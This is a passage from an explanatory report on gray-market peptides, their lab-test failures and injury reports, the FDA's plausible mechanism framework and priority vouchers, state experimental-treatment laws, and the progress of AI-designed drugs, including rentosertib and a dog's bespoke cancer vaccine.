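| All failures | 41.6% | 71.1% |

A wrong amount alone explains nearly four-fifths of the failures under the looser standard. Still, where the named peptide was present, the median amount was 101.8% of the label claim, and half the samples fell between 95% and 109%. In *Unregulated Peptides Lack Purity Testing* (Atta and Varney, 2026), Catherine Varney, an obesity specialist at UVA Health, warns that these products often contain far less than the label claims. That does happen, but a quarter of the vials in this dataset held more than 109%. She also warns of arsenic at up to ten times the acceptable level, though this dataset does not cover metals.

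Quality differed widely between peptides and between sellers. The share of samples passing the looser standard ranged from 22.5% for TB-500 to 67.8% for retatrutide. About 10% of the TB-500 vials (four of about 40) contained no TB-500, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

A subset of 243 samples was also tested for endotoxin, fragments of dead bacteria that can cause fever. Ordinary purity tests do not detect it, and the study found no link between a sample's purity and its endotoxin level. Thirty-six samples (15%) had measurable endotoxin, up to about 40 units. Finnrick says it takes more than 400 units in one injection to cause fever. These readings are therefore more worrying as a sign of unhygienic manufacturing than as a direct danger.

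### Why volunteered samples can mislead

Sellers and buyers chose which samples to submit, so the results may not represent the market. Sellers who are confident in their product are more likely to submit it, and they can pick a good batch, which would make the market look better than it is. Buyers may send in a vial because it looked odd or made them ill, which would have the opposite effect.

The dataset also does not reflect how much each company sells. Suppose 20% of careful sellers' vials fail and 60% of careless sellers' vials fail. A laboratory that receives equal numbers of vials from both groups will report a 40% failure rate. The average buyer's risk is 24% if careful sellers make 90% of sales, but 56% if careless sellers make 90% of sales.

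Laboratories also make mistakes. Finnrick describes one that issued five certificates with amounts that were all off by the same proportion, apparently because it had calibrated a test wrongly. When the permitted margin is only 5% or 10%, an error like this can fail a sample that should have passed.

Mendias and Awan call their failure rates a lower bound because they had no data on sterility, leftover solvents and several other properties. This is true for these samples, since testing those properties too could only add failures. But the failure rate across the whole market could be lower if the samples were worse than average.

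### Reports of injury

The most serious recent reports are of two people who died after taking products sold as retatrutide. FDA received both reports in 2026, according to CBS News' *Two deaths were reported to the FDA*. *The Most Powerful Weight Loss Drug Yet Isn't Approved* (Cara, 2026) reports that one was a 41-year-old woman with obesity whose heart stopped. The other was a 49-year-old who had bought the product online on a nurse's advice, and who had severe dehydration and malnutrition before a cardiac arrest.

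Neither report proves that the product caused the death. Obesity itself raises the risk of heart disease, and it is unclear whether the vials contained retatrutide. Officials have found insulin in other counterfeit weight-loss drugs. The product seems more likely to have contributed to the second death, because drugs of this type can cause severe vomiting and diarrhea, and the resulting dehydration can disturb the heart's rhythm.

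Reports of nonfatal injuries fit the same pattern. Australian officials described a patient who vomited so persistently that their esophagus tore. *Black Market Retatrutide Linked to Multiple Deaths* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions an overdose that led to kidney injury, extreme dehydration and at least a week of diarrhea.

There are few adverse event reports about BPC-157, considering how popular it is. FDA (2026) described three in a staff review for the July meeting of its compounding advisers. Eglovitch gives details of two. A woman had redness and swelling around the injection site for nine days, and a man went to an emergency room with shortness of breath. The woman was also injecting another peptide. FDA could not tell whether BPC-157 was responsible. Two of the three reports involved compounded products, so only one clearly concerns a research-use-only vial.

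Other evidence is weaker still. The FDA's concerns about compounded GHRP-2 and ipamorelin, which make the body release growth hormone, include reports of death, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA identifies safety concerns for compounded peptide injections, including reports of death* (2026). The review *From Regeneration to Analgesia* describes unconfirmed reports of palpitations, anxiety, insomnia and an inability to feel pleasure, posted online by anonymous BPC-157 users.

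Many injuries probably go unreported. In Atta and Varney (2026), *Unregulated Peptide Side Effects Easy to Miss*, Varney says users often have vague symptoms such as muscle aches and fluid retention. They may not connect these symptoms with a peptide or tell their doctor they use one.

### Mistakes with the syringe

Even a good-quality vial can harm someone who injects the wrong amount. Most of the evidence on this comes from compounded and approved weight-loss drugs. By the end of May 2026, the FDA had received 990 adverse event reports for compounded semaglutide and more than 730 for compounded tirzepatide (Buntz, 2026, *FDA logs more than 1,700 adverse event reports*). Thirteen months earlier, the totals were 520 and 480. EMJ GOLD's *FDA steps up crackdown on compounded GLP-1s* reports that the FDA has linked these products to 100 hospital admissions and at least ten deaths.

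Some of the dosing errors were tenfold. UIC's *What Are the Safety Concerns Regarding Compounded GLP-1 Receptor Agonists?* explains that some instructions can confuse patients by telling them to measure the drug in "units", which are marks on a syringe that indicate volume. Pharmacies supply the drugs in different concentrations, so the same number of units can contain very different amounts of drug. Gray-market buyers can make the same mistake, and they usually also have to dissolve the powder themselves. For many of them, a measuring error could matter much more than a vial that contains 10% more drug than its label states.

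Poison centers have recorded a similar problem on a larger scale. America's Poison Centers handled 22,966 cases involving semaglutide, tirzepatide and related drugs from 2019 through 2025, and calls rose by nearly 1,500% over that period. The study covered in HealthDay's *GLP-1 Weight-Loss Boom Linked to Surge in Poison Control Calls* found that most cases were avoidable medication mistakes. Washington State's center has since reported that its calls about these drugs doubled and warned about buying them online, according to KIRO 7's *GLP-1 poison calls double in Washington as weight-loss drugs surge in popularity* (2026).

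Most of the national cases involved accidental errors with approved drugs, so they do not measure the danger of gray-market vials. But if people often make mistakes with drugs that come with official instructions, they are unlikely to make fewer with vials labeled as laboratory chemicals.

### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

Nobody knows how many people use gray-market peptides or how many have been injured, so an injury rate can't be calculated. Two deaths among users of bootleg retatrutide in 2026 would be a death rate of one in 10,000 if 20,000 people took it that year, or one in a million if two million did. Both rates assume that the product caused both deaths and that there were no others.

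Dividing the number of reports by the number of users would not give a reliable injury rate. Semaglutide's maker, Novo Nordisk, estimated in January 2026 that up to 1.5 million Americans were using compounded weight-loss drugs. With FDA's roughly 1,720 reports, that works out to about 1.1 reports per 1,000 users, but the reports accumulated over several years, while the estimate covers users at one time. FDA also believes it hears of only some cases, and some of the reported problems would have happened without the drugs. At least one survey has asked peptide users about emergency visits, but it can give a rate only for the people who answered.

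### How a harm to one user in 1,000 could stay invisible

If a peptide causes a heart problem in one of every 1,000 people who use it for a year, the chance that a group of n such users includes no case is 0.999^n.

| Users observed for a year | Chance of seeing no case |
|---|---|
| 200 (a clinic's patients) | 82% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

A clinic owner with 200 patients could therefore truthfully say that none of them had been harmed, and so could most other clinic owners.

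Now suppose that 100,000 people use the peptide and that 500 of them would develop the same heart problem within a year without it. The peptide causes another 100 cases. Suppose also that one patient in five tells the doctor about the peptide, and that doctors report one in ten of those cases to FDA.

1. Of the 500 unrelated cases, 100 patients mention the peptide, and FDA receives 10 reports.
2. Of the 100 cases that the peptide caused, 20 patients mention it, and FDA receives 2 reports.
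3. FDA therefore receives 12 reports a year, instead of the 10 it would receive if the peptide were harmless.

The peptide would be injuring 100 people a year, but FDA could not recognize two extra reports as a warning. The number of reports varies by more than that from year to year by chance, and without a count of users, FDA would not know to expect ten reports. A randomized trial would need about 86,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from five cases per 1,000 to six.

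A harm is easier to notice if the condition is otherwise very rare, but detecting it can still take years. In November 2026, the FDA required new warnings on semaglutide and related drugs about a possible increase in a rare eye condition that can cause permanent vision loss (FDA, 2026). Doctors had by then been prescribing drugs of this class for more than 20 years. Researchers studying an approved drug can compare prescription records with later diagnoses, but gray-market purchases leave no such records.

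### Benefits depend on which peptide is in the vial

Among gray-market peptides, copies of approved weight-loss drugs have the best evidence of benefit. In the main trials of the approved drugs, people lost an average of 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks on semaglutide and up to 20.9% in 72 weeks on tirzepatide. A buyer whose vial contains the right drug and who takes it correctly can reasonably expect a similar result. As with imported hepatitis C drugs, the main uncertainty is the quality of the copy.

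In a trial reported in September 2026, people with obesity and type 2 diabetes lost up to 20.8% of their weight over 80 weeks on retatrutide, according to a summary in AJMC's *Desperation Over Obesity Care Fuels Risky Injections* (2026). Cara reports losses of up to 30% in other large trials. In August, the drug's developer, Lilly, was preparing to apply for approval and sued sellers of copies (Jensen, 2026, *Lilly files six lawsuits in bid to shut down 'black market'*). No regulator had approved the drug by mid-October. People who bought gray-market retatrutide early seem to have chosen an effective drug, but Lilly's trials tested its own product under medical supervision, not the copies.

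There is much less evidence for peptides that people take for fitness. CJC-1295 and ipamorelin, which act on growth hormone, went through some clinical trials but were never approved. Tesamorelin is approved for reducing abdominal fat in people with HIV, and in its main trial this fat shrank by 18% in 26 weeks. It is unproven as a way for healthy people to look leaner.

### The evidence for and against BPC-157

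BPC-157 has shown promising results in many animal studies. FDA's review describes a study in which rats had surgically made holes between the colon and the skin. From the third day, the holes were about 40% smaller in rats given BPC-157 than in untreated rats, and by day 28 they appeared to have closed. In another study, it reduced stomach and intestinal damage from large amounts of aspirin and similar painkillers by more than 75%. Other experiments suggest that it protects the liver and helps tendons heal after they are cut.

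FDA's reviewers had several reservations:

- In the main gut and liver studies, rats that received 1,000 times as much of the peptide did no better. A drug's effect usually grows with the amount, at least up to a point, so this makes the results harder to explain.
- Researchers often gave the peptide before the injury or immediately afterward. People usually start injecting it when they have been hurt for days or months.
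- Nobody has identified the molecule in the body that BPC-157 acts on.

*From Regeneration to Analgesia* adds that a considerable part of the evidence comes from a single research group. That group, at the University of Zagreb, first made the peptide in the early 1990s. A flaw in its methods may affect dozens of papers, so the results would be much more convincing if independent laboratories reproduced them.

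At least one randomized human trial has tested BPC-157, although Your Local Epidemiologist counted none. The 2005 study, which FDA's staff cited in July, randomly assigned 53 people with ulcerative colitis to enemas of BPC-157 or a placebo for two weeks, and 46 finished. The researchers measured the change in a disease activity score, which falls as patients improve.

| Group | Average change in score | 95% confidence interval |
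|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | −3.2 | −5.58 to −0.82 |
| Placebo | −1.6 | −3.86 to 0.67 |
| Difference | −1.6 | −4.84 to 1.62 |

*Stable Gastric Pentadecapeptide BPC 157 as a Therapy and Safety Key*, a review that supports the peptide, accurately reports that the score fell significantly with BPC-157 but not with the placebo. This is misleading because testing whether the peptide works requires comparing the two groups with each other, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The trial's results are compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit, or a slightly worse result than with the placebo. They also provide little evidence about injections, because the researchers found no BPC-157 in the patients' blood.

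The same review argues that the many animal studies strongly support the peptide's safety. *BPC 157 in Rodent Ischemia–Reperfusion Injury*, a critical review, counters that most of those studies were designed to look for benefits and could have missed harm. The dedicated safety studies are fairly reassuring, though limited. BPC-157 did not damage genes in laboratory tests or cause birth defects in rats. But when rats and dogs received injections for 28 days, their blood clotting changed and some tests suggested an effect on the liver.

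The FDA found no studies of whether BPC-157 causes cancer. This gap is important because one theory is that BPC-157 heals tissue by stimulating the growth of new blood vessels, which tumors also need. A study lasting a few weeks would be too short to show whether it causes cancer.

The human safety data on BPC-157 are also sparse. In *Testimony Before the Food and Drug Administration's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee*, given in July 2026 for the consumer group Public Citizen, Zeldes counted five studies with between two and 26 participants each, apparently leaving out people who received a placebo. None lasted longer than two weeks or tested injections under the skin, which is how many people take the peptide. The studies recorded no serious adverse events, but at most 130 people took part. Even if BPC-157 seriously harmed one person in 1,000 within that time, studies of this size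 would have at least an 88% chance of seeing no cases. Zeldes also said that no new clinical evidence of safety or effectiveness had appeared since 2023.

BPC-157 may work for some injuries, but someone whose tendon heals after a course of injections cannot currently tell whether the peptide helped, because many tendon injuries improve with time and rest.

### How good are the buyers' reasons?

Finnrick (2026) writes that commentators keep asking whether people should use these peptides when "America has already answered" the question. Buyers have reasonable motives, and price is the easiest to check. Mendias and Awan compared the cost of a full course of treatment in April 2026.

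| Course | Gray market (median) | Compounded (median) | Approved product, cash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide, 68 weeks | $973 | $5,004 | $5,633 |
| Tirzepatide, 72 weeks | $4,561 | $9,512 | $7,882 |
| PT-141, for low sexual desire, 24 weeks | $122 | $266 | $4,819 |

The savings are real, especially for semaglutide and PT-141. Compounding saves semaglutide patients only about 11%, and compounded tirzepatide costs more than the brand.

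If tirzepatide failed the looser standard at the overall rate, a buyer who threw away every failed vial would need about 1.7 times as many vials. That would raise the cost to about $7,800, almost the price of the approved drug, before the cost of any tests. Semaglutide would still be far cheaper, at about $1,700. Most buyers save this money by injecting the vial without testing it, and so risk using one that would have failed.

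Unmet need is a stronger argument for using some peptides than others. Many people with obesity cannot afford approved drugs that would help them, and a copy of one may be better than no treatment. The argument is weaker for using BPC-157 to treat ulcerative colitis, because the FDA lists 16 approved drugs for that disease besides steroids. Someone with a persistent tendon injury may have fewer options, but that does not make an untested treatment more likely to work.

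The argument from third-party testing is the newest of the three. Testing gives buyers information that most customers of the AIDS clubs never had, and it can expose sellers whose products are consistently bad. But a certificate describes the vial the laboratory received, and the buyer's vial may come from a different batch. Certificates usually cover identity, amount and purity, but not sterility or metals.

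Mendias and Awan compare peptide testing with services that check illegal drugs for contaminants, but point out that scientists know more about the effects of heroin and cocaine in people than about those of BPC-157 or TB-500.

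## 2025 and 2026: approval for treatments made for one patient

Few companies will pay to test peptides that they cannot patent. Treatments for some genetic diseases face a more basic obstacle because too few people share a mutation to fill a normal trial. In 2025 doctors treated a baby with a gene edit made for his mutation alone, and the FDA has since proposed a way to approve such treatments. The FDA has also tried to review some other drugs much faster, while several states have tried to widen access without the agency.

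### The treatment of KJ

KJ was born in the summer of 2024. Within two days he was lethargic and struggling to breathe. Doctors found high levels of ammonia in his blood and diagnosed CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disease in which the liver cannot clear the ammonia the body makes from protein. The disease affects about one person in 1.3 million, and half of the babies born with it survive early infancy, according to the Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society's *FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies to Treat Rare Diseases*.

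Researchers began making a gene editor for KJ as soon as they knew the diagnosis. This kind of editor is a protein that changes DNA, paired with a short guide molecule that leads it to the right place. The guide has to match the patient's mutation. In mice with a version of KJ's disease, the treatment edited 42% of liver cells.

By five months old, KJ was on the waiting list for a liver transplant. FDA allowed the treatment one week after the team applied, although it can take 30 days. KJ began receiving the editor in early 2025, about six months after his diagnosis. FDA had permitted the team to treat one child through expanded access, but it had not approved the editor. It does not normally expect to use results from expanded access to approve a drug.

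KJ's doctors reported in May 2025 that he could eat more protein, needed half as much of his ammonia-lowering medicine, and had no serious side effects from the treatment. He will probably live with a milder form of the disease, but researchers do not yet know how much the treatment has helped.

KJ's survival alone would be weak evidence, since half of untreated babies survive infancy and he was receiving other care. The change in his diet and medication is more convincing, because the mutation does not correct itself. However, he was treated at a low point, as the Compound Q volunteers were, so some of the improvement may have been chance.

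### Who qualifies for the plausible mechanism framework

Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its center for biological products, used KJ's case as a model in a journal article in November 2025. FDA turned the idea into draft guidance in February 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) sets out the five elements that a developer has to establish:

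1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular fault causes the disease.
2. The therapy acts on that fault or on a biological process closely connected to it.
3. Good records exist of how the disease progresses in untreated patients, which doctors call its natural history.
4. The therapy reached or edited its target. In KJ's case the evidence came from mice.
5. Patients improved, or their disease took a better course than expected.

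The disease must be severely debilitating or life-threatening, and so rare that a randomized trial is usually not feasible. FDA focuses on gene editing and drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, but does not rule out other types of treatment. An FDA official said the framework "could really apply to any diseases, even common" ones that meet the criteria. The law firm Ropes & Gray doubts that many common diseases would meet them, because companies can usually run a randomized trial in a common disease.

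### What replaces a randomized trial

A developer still has to supply "substantial evidence" that the therapy works, the standard Congress set in 1962. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* therefore stresses that the framework is not a new approval pathway. The framework changes the kind of study FDA will accept. FDA expects the first study in humans to supply most of the evidence for approval, so there may be no separate Phase 2 and Phase 3. Researchers can compare patients' condition after treatment with their condition before it, or with records of untreated patients. Biological measurements or trials of a similar editor can provide further support.

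FDA wants results strong enough to rule out chance. Whether a small study can produce such results depends on the records of untreated patients. Suppose the records show that half of untreated babies survived, and every baby in a study survives. The table gives the chance of every baby surviving if the treatment does nothing. The last column assumes that the records are old and that better ordinary care has since raised survival without the treatment to 80%.

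| Babies treated, all of whom survive | Chance if 50% survive untreated | Chance if 80% survive untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

Researchers who trusted the old records would take five survivors as good evidence that the treatment worked, but if ordinary care had improved since then, a useless treatment would produce the same result a third of the time.

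Many rare diseases have no such records. According to Friends of Cancer Research, patient advocates worry that the requirement will exclude the people the framework is meant to help, and they want therapies that only slow a disease to qualify too. FDA recommends that developers start observing future participants early, which is sensible for a disease that progresses over years but would have been little use to KJ.

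### How results pool across patients

If the treatment for each mutation needed its own approval, most would never get it. Makary and Prasad cite a disease with 150 mutations that may require 150 therapies. FDA therefore proposes that one application could cover several mutations in the same gene if the gene editor corrects them in the same way. A single trial could test the different versions of the editor together. After approval, the developer could use the shared mechanism to justify adding versions for mutations that nobody in the trial had.

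Pooling results across versions helps most with assessing safety. If three patients take one version and none has a serious side effect, the true rate of such effects could still be as high as 63%. If 30 patients take ten versions and none has one, the upper limit falls to about 10%. But this calculation treats the ten versions as the same drug. The versions share the editing protein and the particle that delivers it, but each guide may cause its own unintended edits elsewhere in the DNA. The 30 results are therefore weaker evidence about the safety of a new guide than about the safety of the shared parts.

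FDA has issued several more drafts to fill in the details. One proposes standard methods for assessing the safety of gene edits, and another describes how developers can reuse existing data instead of repeating tests. In October 2026 the agency proposed an approval framework for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease (Jensen 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*). Timothy Yu, a scientist who supports the framework, would also require developers to send their manufacturing data and patients' outcomes to a central database, so that one hospital could learn of a failure at another.

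### What developers must track after approval

Approvals under the framework would rest on very few patients, so much of the safety evidence would have to come after approval. FDA says it may require developers to keep collecting safety data, and to check whether the benefit lasts if there is reason to think it could fade. In their article, Makary and Prasad also wanted developers to look for unintended edits and follow children's growth and development.

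The draft has little detail on how FDA would enforce any of this. Companies could fall behind on these studies, as they often have under accelerated approval. An unfinished study may matter even more with gene editing, because an edit can't be reversed as easily as a patient can stop taking a pill.

### Is a plausible mechanism enough?

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts the framework for treatments like KJ's but fears that FDA will apply it too broadly. She cites Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease for which FDA has approved four drugs from the company Sarepta. All four have a plausible mechanism, but she says none has shown a clinical benefit in trials. She would limit the framework to cases where a randomized trial is not feasible. Accelerated approval also began as an exception for desperate patients, but companies now use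 it for nearly a third of cancer drugs.

The fifth element is supposed to prevent this by requiring improvement in patients as well as a good theory. How much protection it gives depends on how strictly FDA interprets improvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that some drugs could also win accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint. The disputed Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was approved on this kind of evidence.

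Developers, by contrast, worry that FDA will not use the flexibility it has described. Ropes & Gray points out that the agency has recently refused to approve several rare-disease treatments whose makers relied on comparisons with past patients, and has asked for randomized trials instead. The Oligonucleotide Therapeutics Society counts at least eight rare-disease drugs that FDA rejected or deferred in about a year. So it is hard to predict whether the agency will be too lenient or too strict.

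The framework does not appear to be final. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is marked "Not for implementation", and the comment period ended in April. FDA received 154 comments, many about manufacturing, according to RAPS. Life Science Leader's *Understanding FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework For Genetic Medicines* (2026) still called it a draft in July. Even a final version would not bind FDA. Developers can follow draft guidance if their evidence meets the existing legal standard, but they have no assurance that reviewers will agree.

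### Priority vouchers

The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which Makary announced in June 2025, shortens the last step before approval. FDA promised to review chosen drugs in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a drug had to serve at least one of five goals: responding to a health crisis, offering a breakthrough, meeting a large unmet need, moving production to the United States, or being affordable. Companies could send in parts of the application early, and a panel of senior officials discussed the reviewers' findings.

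FDA awarded the first nine national priority vouchers in October 2025. By November 2026, it had awarded 22 and approved 12 of the drugs, some at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The approved drugs include a higher dose of semaglutide and the first gene therapy for inherited deafness.

Cutting a drug's review from ten months to two helps people waiting for it, but clinical development took 10 years in 2025, so the whole process becomes about 6% shorter. A voucher also does not help a drug that has not finished its trials, and most drugs in a surge of AI-designed drugs would be at that stage.

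Critics doubted that reviewers could do careful work so quickly. Peter Stein, who used to run FDA's new drugs office, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Reuters' *US FDA delays two drug reviews in new voucher program* (2026) reports that in January 2026 FDA delayed two voucher reviews after its scientists raised concerns, including the death of a patient who had been taking one of the drugs. At least one delay was only two weeks. The deadlines evidently did not stop reviewers from objecting, but The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* reports that staff working on an obesity pill heard that they could skip certain regulatory steps.

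The legal dispute was about who may approve a drug. FDA's career scientists and their supervisors have nearly always made that decision. But RAPS reported that the officials who voted on the first voucher drug did not include the team that had reviewed it. FDA maintains that the responsible center makes the final decision and that the standards are the same. Reuters' *Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program* (2026) describes how some large drug companies still stayed away because of the legal risk. A company could lose its approval if a court found that the wrong official had signed it.

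The program also raised suspicions of favoritism. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reports complaints that the criteria were opaque and that political appointees drove the choices. Some vouchers went to companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by cutting prices. Three went to developers of psychedelic drugs six days after he signed an order promoting such treatments. None of this proves that FDA favored anyone improperly, because affordability was one of the published goals. But the goals were so broad that outsiders can hardly tell whether FDA awarded a voucher on the merits or as a reward for political cooperation.

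### Who leads FDA, and whether vouchers continue

Makary resigned in May 2026, and Prasad's departure had been announced in March. Kyle Diamantas then served as acting commissioner until his resignation took effect on December 4. Sara Brenner succeeded him, also in an acting role (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). She is a former FDA official who had been advising Health Secretary Kennedy (AP, *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner*, 2026). Trump had announced in August that he had picked Heidi Overton, a White House aide, to lead the agency (WTOP News, *Trump picks Dr. Heidi Overton, a top White House aide*, 2026), but she had evidently not taken over when Brenner was appointed.

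FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the program, but HHS says it is continuing and that FDA is refining it. According to one of Reuters' sources, companies can still apply but their applications do not advance, so the program seems to be closed to new drugs. Career scientists again control the timing for the nine drugs still in the program.

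The leadership changes also affect a policy that could matter more than vouchers. In February 2026 Makary and Prasad wrote that FDA would by default require one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials, even for common diseases. About half of the drugs approved in 2025 already relied on a single Phase 3 trial, but the other half might have reached patients sooner under the new default. In July Diamantas backtracked on policies that Makary had issued through journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. Companies would therefore be unwise to plan around a single trial without asking FDA first.

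### State laws on experimental treatments

In 2023 Montana stopped requiring patients to have a life-threatening disease under its Right to Try law, so even healthy people may seek drugs that have completed Phase 1 trials, for example to try to live longer. In 2025 it created a license for "experimental treatment centers", clinics that may sell such drugs. New Hampshire has also widened its law.

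Perhaps 50 people have taken a drug that has just passed Phase 1, and it will probably fail later. If it seriously harms one person in 100, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 was harmed (0.99^50). Someone who is dying may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person has much more to lose.

Other states have passed laws for individualized therapies, starting with Arizona in 2022. These laws cover treatments made for one person from their genetic profile, and name personal cancer vaccines as an example. The patient must have a life-threatening or severely debilitating illness and a doctor's recommendation. The laws don't require a Phase 1 trial, since a product made for one person cannot go through a normal one. The treatment must take place in an institution that has agreed to follow federal rules for protecting research subjects.

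There seems to be no public count of patients treated under any of these laws. Use may well be low, as it has been under the federal Right to Try Act. Like the laetrile laws, these laws leave FDA in control of shipments across state lines, and a company that hopes for FDA approval has good reason not to provoke the agency. Montana's clinics might still attract small companies, which could earn money from a drug years before approval. For individualized therapies, the problem these laws solve may be fairly small, since KJ's doctors needed only a week to get FDA's permission.

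### How far these routes could take an AI-designed therapy

Whether a therapy can use one of these routes depends on the disease, the type of product and whether somebody is willing to develop it. The rules for each route are the same for therapies designed by AI systems.

| AI-designed therapy | Plausible mechanism framework | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Gene edit for a rare inherited mutation | Good fit if the disease is severe and has a known natural history | Individualized-therapy laws may cover it |
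| Personal cancer vaccine | Poor fit, since the mutations it targets often do not cause the cancer and randomized trials are feasible | Individualized-therapy laws cover it |
| New molecule for a common disease | Poor fit, since randomized trials are feasible | Montana's law may cover it after Phase 1 |
| New molecule with no developer | No | No |

AI could be most useful in the first row, where a developer may need many guides that differ only slightly. McDermott reports that FDA also encourages developers to use AI models in some of the testing before human trials. But design is only part of the work. If it took one of the six months between KJ's diagnosis and his treatment, an AI system that did it in a day would still leave about five months of testing, manufacturing and paperwork.

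Manufacturing may be especially hard to shorten. FDA usually exempts companies from some of its manufacturing rules when they make a drug for Phase 1. Ropes & Gray notes that these exemptions may not apply when the first study is also the main evidence for approval. The developer would then have to show that its process reliably makes the same product, even though it may make only a few batches. A patient with a promising sequence and a contract laboratory could not meet that standard alone.

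Reviewers could also run short of time. The acting head of FDA's drug center said the agency "is likely going to be overwhelmed with applications" under the framework. Covering many mutations in one application would reduce the load, but only when the mutations are in the same gene.

KJ had the support of a hospital and a research team, and doctors knew what was causing his disease. Many people who use unapproved treatments have neither advantage. Someone with unexplained chronic pain could ask an AI system for a new peptide today, but the peptide would have no known fault to correct, and the person would have no sponsor to apply to FDA.

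## 2023 to 2026: AI designs treatments and writes personal protocols

The best-documented AI-designed drug is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI both to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. AI sped up parts of rentosertib's development but has not yet shortened others.

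### Fast design, ordinary trials

Insilico now gets from a target to a drug candidate in about 18 months instead of four to six years, but testing its drug rentosertib in people is taking much longer. Phase 2 began in China in April 2023, according to the trade magazine GEN, and the first Phase 3 patient took the drug on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things go well, according to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026).

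| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | About 18 months |
| From the start of Phase 2 to the start of Phase 3 | 3 years and 5 months |
| From the start of Phase 3 to expected approval | 3 to 4 years |

On this schedule, Phases 2 and 3 and the regulatory review will take more than four times as long as the design did. OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years, so rentosertib seems to be moving through them at about the usual pace. Faster design may have saved two and a half to four and a half years. If AI could cut the remaining 18 months of design to a single day, patients would get the drug at most another year and a half sooner.

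The evidence that rentosertib works is encouraging but thin. MedPath reports that the double-blind Phase 2a trial (the smaller, early part of Phase 2) randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* reports that several patients had liver injuries that needed monitoring.

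Each group had only about 18 patients. If individual changes in lung capacity have a standard deviation of 180 mL, the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from almost nothing to 237 mL, twice the measured 119 mL. Phase 3 will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. If half take the drug and half the placebo, the margin of error will shrink from about 118 mL to about 39 mL. The trial will also be long enough to show whether the improvement lasts.

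Most other AI-designed drugs are at an earlier stage of development. Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, had no drug in clinical trials as of January 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI had narrowed 15 million possibilities for treating Huntington's disease to 60, but that none of these was yet a cure.

Antibodies used to be especially hard to design from scratch. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company Chai Discovery reported designing antibodies for 52 targets and making no more than 20 designs for each. For half the targets, at least one design attached to the target. A laboratory can check attachment in weeks, but an antibody that attaches may still fail to treat the disease or provoke a harmful immune reaction. The same uncertainty applies to AI-designed peptides, though they are much easier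 to manufacture. So far, AI-enabled drug programs have had better-than-average results in Phase 1 trials but not in Phase 2.

### A cancer vaccine for a dog

Paul Conyngham, an AI consultant in Sydney with no training in biology, learned in 2024 that his dog Rosie had a fatal skin cancer. Surgery and chemotherapy failed. He first used AI to search for an existing drug that would block a mutated protein in the tumor, but the company that owned the best match refused to supply it. In August 2025 he decided to try a vaccine that would train Rosie's immune system to recognize her tumor's mutations. *The Rosie Protocol* (Conyngham, 2026) gives the fullest account of who did what.

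| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Planning the project and analyzing the tumor's DNA | Conyngham, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok |
| Extracting and sequencing the DNA | The Garvan Institute and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) |
| Suggesting an mRNA vaccine instead of a peptide | Deborah Burnett, a UNSW researcher |
| Making the vaccine, in about six weeks | Pall Thordarson's team at UNSW |
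| Providing ethics approval and giving the injections | The University of Queensland |

Accounts differ on who designed the vaccine. Conyngham writes that Gemini laid out the mRNA sequence and Grok refined it. Stuff (2026) reports that UNSW researchers reviewed his list of mutations and designed the sequence themselves. *ChatGPT and AlphaFold Help Design Personalized Vaccine for Dog with Cancer* (Roberts) quotes Thordarson as saying that Conyngham had used AI to identify the targets and that Thordarson's team "just plugged it into our workflow". All three accounts agree that Conyngham chose the targets with AI and that professionals made the vaccine. Unlike most pet owners, Conyngham also had 17 years of experience in machine learning.

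Getting permission took longer than making the vaccine. UNSW had no process for approving such a treatment and could not have created one before mid-2026. Conyngham spent three months on a 100-page ethics application, according to Reason's *Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer* (2026), and used chatbots to understand the rules. He was then introduced to Rachel Allavena, a Queensland professor who already had approval for a compatible trial. Rosie had her first injection in December 2025 and a booster in February 2026, as Ma reported in *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke* (2026).

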